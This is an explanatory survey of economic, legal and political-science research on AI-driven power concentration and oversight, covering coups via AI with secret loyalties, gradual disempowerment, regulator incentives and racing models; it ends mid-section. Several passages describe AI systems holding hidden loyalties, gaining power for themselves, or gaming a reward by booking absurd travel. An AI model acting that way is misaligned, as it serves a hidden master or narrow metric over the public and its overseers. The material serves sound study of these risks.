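# How economists, lawyers and political scientists study concentrated power and oversight of advanced AI

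## What concentrated power and oversight mean, and which disciplines study them

Power concentration is a shift of control over resources, force or public decisions towards fewer people or organisations. Economists, lawyers and political scientists studied it long before computers existed. They now study artificial intelligence because of the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would rival that of the industrial revolution. Rulers and company heads have always needed other people to do the work, and those people can refuse, resign or leak information. AI systems that did the same work would remove much of that need. A handful of frontier AI companies, those that develop the most capable general AI models, would probably build these systems.

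Extreme power concentration is a state in which a very small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can check it. The world is a long way from that. Hadshar noted in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6%. That figure overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, while gross domestic product (GDP) avoids counting those goods twice. Political power is less evenly spread, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

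### How published definitions differ

Hadshar's profile is about a small number of people gaining the power to make all of the important decisions about the future. AI systems might also gain power for themselves, and many scenarios would involve both, but Hadshar leaves those cases aside because some of the dynamics are specific to humans.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order entrenches itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

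*How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, a call for grant proposals that the non-profit Future of Life Institute opened in 2024, describes concentrated power much more loosely. It can mean a decisive share of the world's resources, control of public attention, or firm control of political authority. The holder can be a government, a company or an AI system that answers to no human.

These differences determine what counts as evidence. A company that overcharged the whole world for AI services for ten years and then lost its lead would fit the Future of Life Institute's description but not Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires permanence. Permanence is hard to establish because researchers can observe that a company has gained market share or that a government has shut out its opponents, but can only argue that nobody will ever undo it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals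 on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, uses "durable control over the lives of everyone else", which is easier to apply but vaguer.

Loose categories also make numbers easy to misread. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds. The experts gave "power centralization" a better than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. But the category also includes the unequal sharing of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the figure is not a probability of extreme power concentration. The researchers also note that it summarises what experts believe and is not a calibrated frequency.

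Concentration is also distinct from disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is the ability of someone outside a decision to see it, question it and stop or change it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding test under which people have control of an AI system only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. The paper distinguishes technical control, which means it is possible to monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which means particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. An off switch gives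 technical control, but it is of little use if the only person allowed to press it would lose their job for doing so. The paper concludes that at most frontier AI companies, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

Accountability is a narrower concept, which comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, a forced resignation, a veto or ruinous publicity. The consequences need only be possible. Transparency alone is not enough. A company that posts a safety report on its website is accountable only if a particular body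 can question the report and impose consequences on the company for what is in it.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) applies the same scheme of information, discussion and sanction to AI. It considers a proposal by Hoffman and Beato to let developers release systems without asking permission. Customers would then act as the forum and punish bad products by refusing to buy them. That works only while customers can buy from another developer, which they can't do under a monopoly. It also leaves out anyone the product harms who never bought it.

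Accountability mostly concerns what an actor has already done, whereas oversight can come before a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that irreversible decisions can be controlled only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand. A seizure of power is an example, since whoever carries it out can abolish the forum that would hold them to account. Oversight can also shift power. Hadshar warns that closer government supervision of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

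### Three routes to extreme concentration

One route is to seize existing institutions, which Hadshar calls a power grab. Coups still happen today, but almost never in mature democracies, and plotters usually need many people to help or at least stand aside. An army that relied on AI systems could lose this protection in several ways. Its suppliers might train the systems to obey a particular official instead of the law, someone might give them a secret loyalty that doesn't show in their normal behavior, or an attacker might hack many of them at once. Longview Philanthropy makes the more general point that once AI does the jobs of soldiers, bureaucrats and judges, few people are left who could object. These scenarios assume that armed forces hand a great deal over to AI without adequate safeguards. Hadshar concedes that this may sound far-fetched and hopes that militaries will be careful,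 but thinks that competition or conflict between great powers could rush them. Even a successful coup in a very powerful country would leave its leaders well short of making every important decision in the world.

Economic forces could also concentrate power without a coup. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better and pay more tax. If automation removed most jobs and AI companies supplied most public revenue, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued. A more extreme possibility is that one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so whoever could replace that labour would have an enormous income. An actor that began with half of world output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would hold 99%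 after about twenty years. But the conditions for this are hard to meet. According to Hadshar, the actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading. The largest economy would have to double its share to reach that starting point. Hadshar calls the economic routes "quite speculative", which seems right for this one, but governments' incentives could weaken without these conditions being met.

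The remaining route is epistemic interference, which damages people's ability to know what is going on and to act on it together. Most people would lose from extreme concentration, so they have good reason to stop it, but they have to notice it first. Companies and governments may hide what their systems can do. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers whose advice is biased towards the company that built them, either because the company wanted that or because nobody checked. Those with better AI could also tailor lobbying campaigns to individual legislators. Hadshar considers epistemic interference the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough by itself. It is also uncertain how well AI persuasion would work on people who know someone is trying to persuade them.

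The routes reinforce one another, as Hadshar illustrates with an invented story. In 2032 an American company, Apex AI, supplies the systems that a government council uses to run the national AI programme. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, which would give the merged company 60% of the compute, or processing power, used to train and run AI models in the United States. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict collapse if the merger fails. Citizens who ask their AI advisers hear a persuasive case for the merger, usually from a system made by one of the two companies. The president's proposal fails without anyone using violence or breaking into anything.

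### What each discipline asks

An economist looking at the Apex merger would ask about market structure and incentives, such as why two companies hold so much of the country's compute and what each side gains from the deal. An economist would also ask what the company knows that the government does not. When one party knows things that the other needs to know, economists call it asymmetric information. It creates a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who knows more than you do to act in your interest. Economists have also recently added power to their research agenda. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists "decision-making power" among nine grand challenges, alongside more familiar subjects such as growth and income distribution.

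Lawyers ask about duties and remedies, such as whether the president has the authority to block the merger, whether Apex's directors owe anything to the public, and, if they break a duty, who can sue them and what the court can order. *Radical Optionality* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a wider dilemma in which too much regulation could forfeit the benefits of transformative AI and too little could be disastrous for public safety and national security. Much legal work is more practical. A LawAI memorandum on American law, for example, examines whether the government could oversee AI under its existing powers, without a new statute. The short answer is no, and most of the memorandum examines how far those powers reach.

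Political scientists ask who can make whom obey, and why, so they would want to know why the president gave way. The constitution may not have changed, yet a decision that belonged to an elected official now depends on a company's advice. The same question applies to soldiers, civil servants and judges, whose obedience a ruler has to earn, buy or compel. If machines take over those jobs, political scientists have to work out which limits on government came from written rules and which came from the need for human cooperation.

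Technical safety research studies AI systems themselves, to make them behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Its central concern is alignment, which means that a system pursues the goals it is meant to pursue. This research overlaps with the study of concentrated power in some areas, such as alignment audits, which examine a trained model for goals or loyalties that its developer did not disclose or intend. But a perfectly aligned system can serve a dictator, and alignment research by itself does not settle whose goals the system ought to serve. Success in alignment could even remove an obstacle to seizing power, since Hadshar observes that people who want to do so may hesitate to use AI that might turn on them.

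### The kinds of evidence

Researchers in these disciplines use six kinds of evidence. A model, in the economist's sense, is a set of assumptions about what people want and can do, used to work out how they would act. In a legal argument, a lawyer reasons from statutes, cases and principles to what the law requires, which is called doctrinal analysis. A case study examines one episode closely, such as a coup or the break-up of a monopoly. Data are measurements of the world as it is; *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, measured concentration in every layer of the AI supply chain on a single index. An experiment compares people or AI systems under conditions that the researcher assigns at random, while in a natural experiment an event outside the researcher's control assigns the conditions almost at random. A survey collects people's beliefs or preferences, and a survey experiment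 gives respondents different wordings or scenarios at random to measure the effect.

Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on extreme power concentration, because the AI systems that would matter most do not yet exist and the events that researchers fear have not happened. Modelers therefore have to assume such systems. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, report that the economists at their 2025 conference were told to "start with the assumption that a technology like that exists". Their conclusions are informative about transformative AI only as far as the assumptions are right. Past coups took place in armies made up of people, and AI might change that. Market data describe this year's companies, and participants in experiments react to present-day AI or to fictional scenarios in which they have nothing at stake. Legal argument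 comes closest to direct evidence, because statutes already bind companies and governments, but there is no guarantee that anyone will be able to enforce them. Longview Philanthropy, which funds research on the problem, admits that it lacks detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold.

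## Economic theory: how AI could turn market power into political power

The economic route to concentrated power has two steps. A few companies first have to gain market power, which is the ability to keep prices above costs without losing customers to rivals. Someone then has to use the resulting profits to gain control over public decisions. Economists have mostly modelled these steps separately, and much of the theory about the second step is older than modern AI.

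### How many companies the market can support

A company must spend a great deal on a frontier model before it has any customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of cost. The largest is for training the basic model; computing for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as medical records, costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. The average cost per customer therefore falls as a company grows, which economists call economies of scale. The same model can also check code and plan a holiday, so a company that serves one industry can enter another cheaply.

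In the fifteen years to 2024, leading developers roughly quadrupled the compute they used to train their largest models every year. Chips became cheaper over the same period, so spending on that compute only tripled each year.

Suppose n equal companies sell similar models, and each earns 100/(n+1)² billion dollars over the life of a model, before paying to train it. This is the textbook result for companies that decide how much to sell and then accept the price that clears the market. Each company's earnings fall quickly as n grows, because rivals split the customers and push the price down. If each company must pay a fixed training cost F, new companies will enter only as long as they can earn at least F.

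| Training cost F ($ billion) | Companies the market can support | Earnings of each ($ billion) | What one more company would earn ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 11.1 |

At a training cost of $25 billion, only one company is left, although it has done nothing to exclude the others. But the market may grow too. If the 100 in the formula became 2,500, nine companies could again cover that cost. The number of companies that can survive depends on the size of the market relative to the training cost, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will rise faster.

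The example may also be too optimistic about competition, because it leaves out price wars, which can later give way to monopoly. When two models are nearly interchangeable, each company can undercut the other until the price covers only the cost of running the model, and neither recovers what it spent on training. Korinek and Vipra saw signs of this in late 2024, when the best models were almost equally good and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Digital platforms went through a similar period in the early 2000s, when many companies lost money for years, each hoping to be among the few that survived.

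### Data, feedback loops and control of suppliers

Developers also need data and skilled people. High-quality public text is running out, and many websites now block the programs that collect it. This favours companies with their own data, such as Google with YouTube. Skilled researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them.

Users' conversations supply training data that improves the model and attracts more users, but this effect is weaker than it sounds. Korinek and Vipra say that such data are not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if each additional batch of data helps less than the last, a company that is behind can benefit more from additional data than the leader. ChatGPT's users also gain little when other people join, unlike the users of a social network.

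A different loop could be much stronger. A developer with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, and move further ahead. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help would leave every competitor behind. Korinek and Vipra say this would happen only if further progress did not become difficult too quickly. Nobody has measured how quickly the difficulty increases for systems more capable than today's.

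Companies can also extend their market power through vertical integration, which means controlling successive stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and builds the models into Gmail. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through its investment in the company. Because Microsoft was also developing its own models, Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to stifle OpenAI. Integration can also lower prices for customers, because a separate chip designer, cloud provider and model developer would each add a profit margin. Those who apply competition law have to weigh that saving against the harm to rivals.

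The prediction of a single winner has not come true so far. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. Fourteen months later, sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. In 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* found that model development was still the least concentrated layer of the supply chain, so the market power may end up with the suppliers of chips and minerals.

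AI could also change the size of companies that merely use it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) is a formal model in which companies tend towards the size that gives the most output per unit of size. If AI makes a company's members more competent at their tasks but the mix of members stays the same, that size doesn't change. It changes only with how well the members coordinate on average. The paper presents its results as properties of the model, not forecasts, but they suggest that scores on tests of individual tasks are a poor guide to whether AI will produce giant companies.

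### What cheap imitation and open-weight models change

Training costs keep rivals out only if every rival has to pay them. Suppose training a model from scratch costs $12 billion, copying it costs $0.5 billion, and copies appear halfway through the model's life. By the formula above, the original developer earns $12.5 billion while it has no competitors and another $0.5 billion as one of nine companies, which just covers its costs. If the copies appeared after a quarter of the model's life, it would earn about $7 billion in total, and no company that foresaw this would train the model. Cheap imitation prevents monopoly, but if it comes too early, companies have no reason to pay for a frontier model. The delay before competitors catch up therefore matters as much as the cost of training.

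Some developers give away open-weight models, which means anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Korinek and Vipra explain that this suited Meta, the owner of Facebook, because the company makes its money from advertising and its first Llama model was too far behind the leaders to sell. The licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, which kept the model away from Meta's main competitors. A developer in Meta's position may stop giving models away once it catches up, so the supply of free models depends on its business strategy.

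Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that open weights shift the barrier to access rather than remove it, because users still need chips and technical expertise to run the model. They point out that the number of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, matters as well as their quality. A ministry or company that runs a million copies of a model has far more capacity than a citizen who runs one. Falling running costs counteract this advantage, since many tasks need only a model that is good enough. If models became dangerous, however, releasing them freely might no longer be acceptable, and Korinek and Vipra concede that safety may then require giving up some competition.

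### How companies turn money into political power

Standard economic theory treats a company as one of many contracting parties, with no power to change the rules. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, rejects that assumption. Zingales argues that the more market power companies have, the more able they are to gain political power and the more they need it. They can then use political power to make more money. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence in the Renaissance.

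Profits give companies with market power the ability to seek political power. According to an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, they also need political power, because a democratic government can justify taking over a monopoly as correcting a distorted market. The companies with the most market power therefore have the most to fear from the government, and they try to control it before it can take them over.

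The entry example shows that companies may also spend on politics to keep rivals out. If training costs $12 billion, a lone company earns $25 billion and keeps $13 billion, while a second company would earn only $11.1 billion and so stays out. A law that forced the lone company to share its model with a rival would cut its earnings from $25 billion to $11.1 billion, so it would pay almost $14 billion to block the law. If there are already nine companies, a tenth would reduce each one's earnings by only about $0.17 billion, and each would prefer that the other eight pay for the lobbying. Market share alone doesn't always show how much a company can spend on politics. If training cost $25 billion, the lone company would have a monopoly but no profit to spend.

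In a summary of Zingales's paper, the CFA Institute (2018), an association of investment professionals, says that the extent of this circle depends on six factors outside the market, including the media, the independence of prosecutors and courts, and campaign finance laws. The same monopoly could therefore have a great deal of political power in one country and little in another. The theory also doesn't include an estimate of how much influence a given sum buys. Estimates based on ordinary lobbying might not apply to a company whose AI systems advise the officials it lobbies.

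Formal rights may not stop the wealthy either. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) distinguish legal power, such as the right to vote, from de facto power, such as the ability to pay for lobbyists or armed men. When the law gives ordinary citizens more power, the elite has more reason to invest in de facto power, which can partly or completely offset the reform. One possible result is a "captured democracy", which survives as a democracy but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite.

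### Why elites share power

Elites created most democracies even though they lose from democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), explain this by the threat of revolt. Let Y be total income, λ the share of the population that is poor, and μ the fraction of income that a revolt would destroy. After a successful revolt, the poor would divide the remaining income among themselves, so with the size of the population set to one, each would get (1−μ)Y/λ. The poor gain from revolt if this is more than each of them has now.

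In a society where the average income is 100 and the poorest 90% of people have 33 each, the poor receive about 30% of all income and the rich about 70%. If a revolt would destroy half of all income (μ = 0.5) and the poor would share the rest, each would get 50/0.9, or about 55.6, so they would gain by revolting. If it would destroy 80% (μ = 0.8), each would get only 20/0.9, or about 22.2, and would be better off not revolting. The dividing line is about 70%, which equals the rich group's share of income, so the poor would accept more destruction in a more unequal society.

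When μ is 0.5, the elite can prevent a revolt by raising each poor person's income to 55.6. If taxes cause no waste, this costs the elite about 20 and leaves it with 50, whereas a successful revolt would leave it with nothing. But the poor may not believe a promise to share income, because a threat of revolt usually arises in a crisis, such as a war or a failed harvest, and the elite could stop paying once the threat fades. People who expect this may revolt anyway. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, because the majority will then set future taxes.

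Rebels also have to organise, which is hard because each one runs a personal risk, while people who stay at home benefit too. Everyone would therefore rather leave the fighting to others. Acemoglu and Robinson treat greater difficulty in organising as similar to a higher μ.

According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, the revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 came before democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. This order fits the theory, but reformers in those countries may also have been following ideas from abroad.

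### What automation would do to the threat

Acemoglu and Robinson built their model for societies with human workers and soldiers. Extending it to AI gives a mixed result, because automating labour has different effects from automating the security forces.

Automating labour would, by itself, make revolt more attractive. Suppose total income stayed at 100 but machines replaced most workers, so that each poor person's income fell from 33 to 10. The poor would then gain from a revolt even if it destroyed 90% of the economy, because dividing the remaining 10 among the poor, who make up 0.9 of the population, would give each about 11.1. But workers would lose the power to strike, another threat that citizens use to win concessions in the model, because an employer who no longer needs workers has no reason to bargain with them.

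Automating the security forces could then remove the threat of revolt. Machines don't refuse orders to fire on a crowd, and surveillance makes it harder to organise one. If these changes raised μ to 0.95, a revolt would yield only about 5.6 each, and people with an income of 10 would not revolt. Security forces also affect the chance of success, which the simple model sets at 100%. If a failed revolt left the rebels with nothing, those in the original example, with μ at 0.5, would need at least a 59% chance of winning for a revolt to be worthwhile. An automated army could reduce their chance to almost zero.

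Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Democratization or repression?*, describe a "tough" elite that can put down any revolt at no cost. It concedes nothing, and the poor don't rebel because they know they would lose. An absence of unrest in such a society would not mean that people were content.

Automation might lead an elite to choose repression even without making it free. In the same paper, the poor may be unsure how strong the elite is and take a small concession as a sign of weakness, so the elite may have to choose between full democracy and repression. In one equilibrium of the model, an elite of middling strength chooses whichever is cheaper. Automation could change that choice if it made repression cost less than the taxes a democracy would impose.

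These conclusions depend on quantities that nobody can measure yet, including μ, which can't be observed for automated forces of this kind because no society has them. Automation could even lower μ. Acemoglu and Robinson note that μ partly reflects how well rebels could use the economy after taking it over, and captured machines might keep working without their old managers. Sharp and colleagues add that AI agents could help activists run their campaigns. The model also treats the elite as one player, but several companies, generals and ministries might control the machines, and some of them might want the public on their side.

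### The "Gradual Disempowerment" argument

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite takes advantage of the public's weakness. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. Their argument, made without a formal model, starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

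The state needs healthy, productive taxpayers. It also recruits its police and soldiers from its citizens, so it can't antagonise them too much, and it relies on human officials and judges, who use their discretion when they apply its laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three kinds of dependence, and compare the result to states that live on oil revenue.

Competition would push organisations to replace people with AI even if few people wanted the result. A company that insisted on close human supervision would be slower than a rival that let AI systems decide, and a state that kept human soldiers might fall behind one that didn't. Tax and employment law add to this pressure, because employers pay social security contributions for people but not for software. Workers who expect machines to take over a skill also have less reason to learn it, which makes their replacement more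 likely.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part of society can influence another for any purpose, good or bad. A government can regulate companies to correct a problem, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both public policy and public attitudes. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for campaigns against any law that protected those workers.

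In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, people may live well, perhaps better than today, but no longer direct the economy or the government. In the worse one, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither outcome has to involve extreme power concentration, since power might pass to AI systems and leave no human group in charge.

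### Objections to the argument

One objection is that citizens would still have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory partly supports this objection, because in it democracy serves to keep concessions in place after the threat that produced them has faded. A majority that had lost its wages could vote for heavy taxes on the owners of the machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and anyone checking the advice might need another AI system. The 2008 model of captured democracy shows that elections can coexist with rule in the elite's interest, but it doesn't establish how likely this is. Acemoglu and Robinson also find that greater inequality makes democracies less stable, since the elite has more to gain from a coup. The disagreement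 is over whether legal rights can last when the people who hold them are no longer needed as workers or soldiers. Evidence from existing democracies can't settle this, because all of them have needed their citizens in both roles.

Another answer is to spread the ownership of AI, so that people receive profits in place of wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people well off. But they object that a government gains power over people when it provides most of their income instead of depending on taxes from their earnings. This objection is strong against state payments but weaker against shares that people own themselves, because that income wouldn't come from the government. Shareholders still need courts and police to protect their property, however, and a small shareholder may receive dividends without any say in what the company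 does. Wide ownership would do more to prevent control by a few companies than to restrain a state that no longer needed its citizens.

Labour might also stay scarce. If a product requires ten tasks and machines can do nine of them, output is limited by the people who do the tenth, and they can demand high wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages are weak evidence against the argument. But the collapse follows from the assumption that every task will eventually be automated. If some tasks always needed people, because machines couldn't do them or because customers preferred a human, wages might never collapse. Even then, political influence would depend on how many people did those tasks. If only a few thousand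 engineers were indispensable, they would have considerable bargaining power, but the rest of the population might have very little.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario both assume that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while human influence declines. But AI development needs investors, electricity and functioning governments. If disempowerment caused serious unrest or a collapse in consumer spending, it could interrupt the technological progress driving it. Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that AI systems could keep the economy running before people had lost the ability to stop them.

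Better measurements could narrow some of these disagreements. Kulveit and colleagues propose recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Researchers could use these figures to check whether companies are handing over decisions as quickly as predicted. Political influence would be harder to measure, since a minister who always follows an AI system's advice may be deferring to it or simply agreeing with it.

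## Economic theory: incentives of companies, rivals and regulators

The public faces a principal-agent problem when it wants frontier AI companies to take precautions, as does a minister who can't tell good advice from bad. The public, as the principal, can't check the companies itself, so it relies on a regulator as its agent, and the regulator then has to influence the companies.

Each of these relationships can fail in two ways. The agent may do something the principal can't see, which economists call moral hazard. For example, a company might report a safety test that its staff never finished. The agent may also hide a fact, such as how capable an unreleased model is. The public has the same difficulty with the regulator, because a careful regulator and an idle one can both report a year without accidents.

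### An inspection example

Suppose a company gains $200 million by skipping a safety step and releasing its model earlier. The fine for a breach is $1 billion, and an inspection has a 50% chance of finding a breach if there is one. If the regulator inspects a share p of cases, the expected fine for skipping the step is p × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $500 million × p. Compliance pays only if this is at least $200 million, so the regulator must inspect at least 40% of cases.

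A regulator can save money on inspections by raising the fine, but only up to the amount a company can pay. A $5 billion fine would deter a company that could pay it even if the regulator inspected only 8% of cases. A company that could pay at most $300 million would expect to lose only $150 million even if the regulator inspected every case, so it would still profit from skipping the step. The largest AI companies could afford a billion-dollar fine, but none could cover the damage from a catastrophe. A company worth $500 billion loses the same amount whether its model does $1 trillion or $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of paying compensation gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

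Inspectors also need to know what to look for. If only the company understands what its model can do, inspectors might find only one breach in ten. The expected fine would then be at most $100 million, too little to deter the company at any inspection rate. The regulator also may not know how much the company would gain from a breach. If an early release is worth $600 million, the original fine can't deter the breach, and the company has no reason to reveal what the release is worth.

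The regulator has incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs it $5 million and it values catching a breach at $100 million. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 10% of companies skip the step. If every company complied, the regulator would stop inspecting, and companies would start skipping the step again. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, the regulator inspects 40% of cases and 10% of companies skip the step. Doubling the fine would halve the inspection rate but leave the breach rate at 10%, because the breach rate depends on the regulator's costs and rewards. A law requiring the regulator to inspect slightly more than 40% of cases would deter every company from skipping the step.

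In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study algorithms whose harmful side effects are very uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing alone achieves the best result for society. When tests are cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability for harm comes close, even if developers can't pay for all the damage they cause. Testing gives the regulator information it would otherwise lack, and liability gives developers a reason to act on the results.

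### What to regulate, and when

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rules that apply before a model is trained, between training and release, and after release. The chapter came out of a 2024 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, where economists and political scientists discussed when regulators should intervene.

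A regulator could forbid a lender to train its loan-scoring algorithm on postcodes, but the ban would apply even if postcodes made the scores more accurate. It could instead fine the lender when too many borrowers default, but a recession can cause defaults too. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues write more generally in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the conference volume, that rules about inputs can limit the benefits of AI and rules about outcomes can punish companies for bad luck. The regulator could avoid both problems by running the finished algorithm on sample applicants before release.

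Gillis and colleagues add that the regulator can set a rule for one stage and check compliance at another. For instance, it could require a model to meet a standard on its release date and examine a stored copy only after a complaint. Their approach suits credit scoring, where the algorithm has one task, but a frontier model has so many uses that a sample of tests may miss the dangerous ones.

According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of his chapter, Gans favours market design, which means setting the rules under which companies trade and compete. He considers this generally more efficient than regulating an algorithm or its inputs.

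Furman's chapter contrasts cost-benefit analysis with the precautionary principle. Suppose a model would bring society $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a cost-benefit analyst would approve the model, while a regulator following a strict precautionary principle would refuse until the developer showed that it was safe. If the chance were 5%, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the analyst would refuse too. Nobody knows the probability of such damage from transformative AI, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on a guess.

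These proposals assume a regulator that serves the public. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes policymaking in practice as "a brutal battle between interest groups", far from the textbook account of a careful balancing of benefits and harms. A new technology creates a new interest group, an industry whose political influence grows with its market. Policymakers who act early know little about the technology, but if they wait while the industry grows, they risk regulatory capture, in which the industry steers the regulator meant to control it.

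### Incomplete contracts with AI systems

No regulation or employment contract can cover every case. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to AI systems. It treats the developer as the principal, the system as the agent, and the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour in training, as a kind of contract. Misalignment arises when the reward function differs from what the people concerned value.

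Suppose a company pays an assistant a bonus for every dollar saved on travel. The contract doesn't require that staff arrive on time for their meetings, but a human assistant would be very unlikely to book a three-day train journey to save $50, because it would go against common sense and custom and could cost the assistant the job. An AI system trained only to reduce spending might book the train.

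Because even a longer contract would have gaps, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on how to build systems that can draw on outside norms and institutions, as people do when they interpret an incomplete contract. Such a system might also refuse an illegal order from its owner, which would make it less useful for seizing power. Unlike a human employee, who has a reputation to protect and can be sued, an AI system may have nothing comparable to lose. But developers can shape what a system aims at, which no employer can do with an employee.

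### How fast to adopt a risky technology

If nobody can specify good behaviour in advance, society may want to adopt AI slowly and correct mistakes along the way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors in which society learns over time how dangerous a new technology is. In their model, the best path of adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, since there is more to lose. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt the technology inefficiently. They find that applying the same regulation to every sector helps but is generally not enough to correct this.

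The best speed of adoption depends on how people learn about the risks. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if regulators discover harms only by watching AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. This argument is persuasive for biased hiring software, which a company can withdraw, but much weaker for a harm that nobody could reverse, such as a seizure of power.

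Competition can lead companies to release AI too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies release it too early when the first to market gains a lasting advantage. But a company may also wait too long, hoping to learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them.

### A model of the race

The best-known model of this competition, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the rivalry between today's AI companies. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

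A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

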